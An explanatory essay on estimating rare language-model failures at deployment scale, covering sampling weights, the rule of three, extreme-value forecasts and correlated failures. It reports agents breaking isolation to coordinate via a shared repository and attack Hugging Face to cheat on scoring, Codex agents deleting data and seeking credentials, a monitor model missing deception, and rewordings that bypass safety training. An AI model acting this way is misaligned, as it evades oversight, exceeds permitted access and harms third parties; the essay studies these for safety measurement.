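The correction also assumes that the test prompts within each group resemble real ones. Challenging Prompts would not meet this condition, because OpenAI collected conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. Weighting its self-harm prompts by the share of real conversations that involve self-harm would still overestimate the failure rate, because most real self-harm conversations are easier for a model to handle.

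### What old traffic leaves out

The strongest objections to deployment weights concern whose situations get counted. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, API and Codex use, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning to ask for forbidden help has a reason to choose a temporary chat. Suppose the sampled part makes up 60% of all traffic and has a rate of 10 per 100,000. If the rate in the rest is 50 per 100,000, the overall rate is 26 per 100,000, and taking more samples from the first part would not reveal it.

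Users can also change with the model. A model that is better at programming attracts more programmers, much as Venn's premiums would have changed who bought which policy. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, which should help with gradual changes.

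Old conversations won't help estimate rates for a new tool, because none of them includes it. If a release lets the model send email for the first time, the old traffic gives zero weight to every situation in which the model could email the wrong person. The finding that old conversation openings caused errors of at most about 2.5 comes from successive versions of the same chat product, and the researchers warn against applying it to larger changes in what a model can do.

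Past frequencies are misleading when attackers are involved, even if the sample is complete. Attackers look for prompts that work on the new model, and nobody may have had a reason to send those prompts to the old one. Suppose someone finds a wording that makes a model produce harassment 90% of the time. If the wording didn't appear in last month's traffic, it has no weight in an estimate based on that traffic. If it then spreads until one message in 10,000 uses it, it adds 9 incidents per 100,000 messages, which would roughly double the 8.6 that OpenAI forecast for harassment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

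For attacks, OpenAI uses figures closer to a maximum. In one test in the Astra system card, the model passes a set of attacks only if it withstands all of them. In another, an outside company estimated that attackers who hide instructions in web pages or files, given 15 attempts, would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't depend on how common such attacks are, so they can't be used to predict how many will occur.

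The two kinds of test can also seem to disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that August's updates, describes tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies in conversations about self-harm. The share of safe replies fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. Both results can be right if real users rarely have conversations like the simulated ones. The drop in the simulated tests is still a reason to fix the model, since the few people who do have such conversations may be in serious danger.

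### Counting replies, users or harm

Even with complete records, an evaluator has to decide what to treat as one unit of use. The OpenAI simulation samples user messages, so someone who sends a thousand messages counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends ten.

Suppose 99 people send a chatbot ten messages each in a month and one lonely person sends 1,000. The chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence in 0.1% of its replies to the 99 people and 5% of its replies to the lonely person.

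| What the evaluator averages over | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies | 2.6% of replies |
| Users, each with the same weight | 0.15% on average |
| Users with at least one such reply | about 2% of users |

A company can use the first figure to estimate how many bad replies to expect. The second is the chance of a bad reply if we pick a user at random and then pick at random one of the replies that user received. A public health official might prefer the third, although it counts a user who received one bad reply the same as a user who received fifty. All three describe the same month of real use, so saying that a rate reflects real use doesn't identify which one it is.

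None of them accounts for the severity of each incident. In the Codex simulation, a monitor graded severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised flags at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised 34 flags at level 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol, and none at level 4 for either.

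Counting every flag equally gives an improvement of about 30%, but almost all of those flags are minor overstatements. Counting only the serious cases, those at level 3, gives 53%. If an evaluator gives every level 3 flag the same weight and every lesser flag the same smaller weight, the improvement must fall between these two figures. She can therefore say that Astra did better without deciding how much worse a deleted database is than an exaggerated claim of success. She would have to decide that if one model had fewer minor failures but more serious ones. Finer categories can also bring the problem back, because Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, even though its total was lower.

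## How large deployments make rare misbehavior likely

OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks produced no incidents at the highest severity level. A test of that size can easily miss a behavior that is almost certain to appear once a product has handled a hundred million tasks.

If a behavior occurs in one of every million interactions, and the interactions are independent, the formula for the chance of at least one success in n attempts also gives the chance of at least one incident in n interactions.

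| Interactions | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The model would produce about 365 harmful responses a year, an average of one a day, but about 37% of days (134 a year) would have none, 37% would have exactly one and 26% would have more. The paper also notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, the same rate would produce about a thousand harmful responses daily.

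### What a clean test rules out

If n safety tests find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, the same limit given earlier for a failed search. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million interactions.

To derive the rule, we ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. At a failure rate of p, all 1,000 tests pass with probability (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

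p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is close to −np. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n for any large n.

For the Codex simulation, the upper limit is about 55 of the most severe incidents per million tasks, assuming the monitor would have caught them. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but an evaluator would need three million tests without such an incident to lower the limit to one per million.

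The rule also assumes independent tests. If 1,000 clean responses come from only 20 prompts, each of which either always or never causes a failure, the limit rises to 14%.

Deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, also measures sufficiently rare behavior poorly, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes. Even if OpenAI had used all 1.3 million conversations in its study to test one model, a behavior with a rate of one in ten million would have had only a 12% chance of appearing. Rarity also makes grading harder. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent responses and the behavior occurs once in a million, the judge will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real incident.

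### Forecasting from near misses

When a test samples one response per query and none is harmful, a query with a 1% chance of a harmful response looks the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use differences in these chances to forecast failures that testing hasn't yet produced. They measure each test query's probability of producing the harmful behavior, called its elicitation probability. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries and extrapolate to a larger deployment.

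Wu and Hilton's earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied a narrower case, where the behavior is producing one particular token. On small models, importance sampling gave better estimates on average than extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among those queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior if the model answers each query once:

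1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

The table compares two hypothetical deployments of 100,000 queries each. In the first, every query has an elicitation probability of 0.00001. In the second, one query has a probability of 0.9 and the rest have a probability of 0.

| | Many weak queries | One strong query |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behavior frequency above 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
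| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably cause the behavior would find nothing wrong with the first deployment, even though it will probably produce an incident.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. Next, they fit a straight line through the ten points,

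log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. For a deployment of n queries, they find the point on the line where S is 1/n and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum and minimum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution, however the sample's ordinary values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the logarithm of S nearly linear for high scores.

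An invented test of 1,000 queries shows what the line implies.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 32% | forecast |

Each tenfold step halves the logarithm of the probability, which raises the score by a constant amount. If the evaluator sampled one response per query, she would almost certainly see no failures in her test. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, though, she should expect one query that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

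### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

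They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
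| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method does badly because ordinary queries, which make up most of the test set, determine the shape of its curve. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

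The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the share of forecasts within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it. This takes little compute, but the specific-answer version doesn't count the same information worded any other way. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts of whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the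 time.

The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries with slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude and their experiments covered at most three.

They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest using past traffic or a small beta test to meet this condition, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

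### Kinds of query that the test never included

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast for one behavior, starting a response with an offensive word, on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

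The paper traces the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. The true curve may also bend away from the straight line, which can cause an error in either direction. Finally, the deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one query in 100,000 is written in a code that gets past the model's safety training half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, while a deployment of a million has a chance of over 99.99%. A forecast based on the test will therefore usually miss the problem, even if the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the two distributions differ even slightly, the gap between their worst cases can become arbitrarily large as the deployment grows.

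A forecaster can't learn about queries it has no information on, so one proposal is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a version without one made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on the largest models.

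To measure each elicitation probability with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of situations. They sample from a copy of the model whose internal activity they have altered to make harmful responses more common. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

A single response per request can miss harmful answers that a model would give if sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

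Small changes in wording also affected the risk. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A request that looks safe in one wording can therefore lead to harmful answers when millions of people phrase it differently.

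For the rarest behaviors, even importance sampling can fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over prompts often find none that trigger the behavior, so the estimate falls to zero. An evaluator can instead divide a rare event into more likely steps and measure each with a manageable number of samples. If a tenth of prompts reach a first risk level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for six levels, the chance of reaching the last is one in a million. This works only if the score that defines the levels tracks progress toward the failure.

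### Copies that fail together

The calculations at the start of this section assume that interactions are independent. But failures cluster when many copies of a model meet the same situation, such as when an update breaks a tool they all use or a jailbreak spreads online. They also cluster when one copy's output becomes part of another's input. Sharing the same weights doesn't by itself link the copies' failures, because copies with unrelated tasks sample their responses separately.

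Each row of the next table covers a million interactions with a failure rate of one in a million. The rows differ in how many interactions fail together.

| Interactions that fail together | Chance of any failure | Failures if it happens | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | usually 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 |

Clustering makes failures less likely to occur at all but much larger when they do. A clean record over a million interactions gives an operator good evidence against a high rate of separate failures, but much weaker evidence against a single cause that would affect every copy at once.

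A hacking incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how agents can influence one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository.

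About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. METR also found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Although many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, METR describes only one that refused to take part.

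The 700 attackers can't count as 700 independent failures. Probably far fewer agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been unable to communicate. The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board but only a few percent of those OpenAI had launched, and an evaluator couldn't apply either rate to the next test.

The number of agents still mattered, because only one of them had to discover a way to communicate. If each of 20,000 isolated agents had a 1 in 5,000 chance of discovering one, at least one agent would succeed 98% of the time, compared with 2% in a trial with 100 agents. In the real incident, OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6. New agents were communicating again within a day of starting work, and two of them set up separate boards about five hours apart.

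A monitor that misses 1% of incidents would leave 10 out of 1,000 undetected, but it could miss more if its mistakes are related to what caused the incidents. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the agents' transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did this deliberately, but warns that METR's own account may contain errors it didn't catch.

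### The worst case a deployment meets

Unlike the maximum M, the worst situation that comes up in a deployment depends on both the reference distribution and the number of draws. In the coding example, the assistant deletes the test 95% of the time in situation D. The table gives the chance that D comes up at least once.

| Tasks | Everyday weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 94% |
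| 1,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

The weights greatly affect the chance of at least one deletion over ten tasks, but that effect almost disappears over 100,000 tasks because, in a large enough deployment, somebody will run into the worst situation without looking for it. The expected number of deletions, however, still differs by a factor of more than 450.

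### Near-certain events and grave ones

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* warns that large-scale use can make low-probability events "eventual certainties". Whether such an event happens depends on its rate and on how long the model stays in use. At a billion interactions a day, a behavior that occurs on average once in ten billion interactions has a 95% chance of appearing within a month. If the rate is one in a trillion, the chance is 3%, and the developer may replace the model before the behavior appears.

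A nearly certain event can also be unimportant. The offensive first words that Schwarzer and Niekum studied would appear many times a day in a large enough deployment, but a company could apologize and fix the problem. For minor harms like this, the expected number of incidents is usually the most useful figure. If a single incident could kill people, the chance of at least one matters more, and even a 3% chance may be too high.

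The harm also depends on what happens after the response. Suppose a model gives out dangerous technical information a thousand times a day, and one recipient in a million is able and willing to use it. On average, someone would use it about once every three years. This estimate assumes harmful answers go to a typical mix of users. People determined to cause harm will keep asking and rewording the question, so they may receive far more than their share of the answers.
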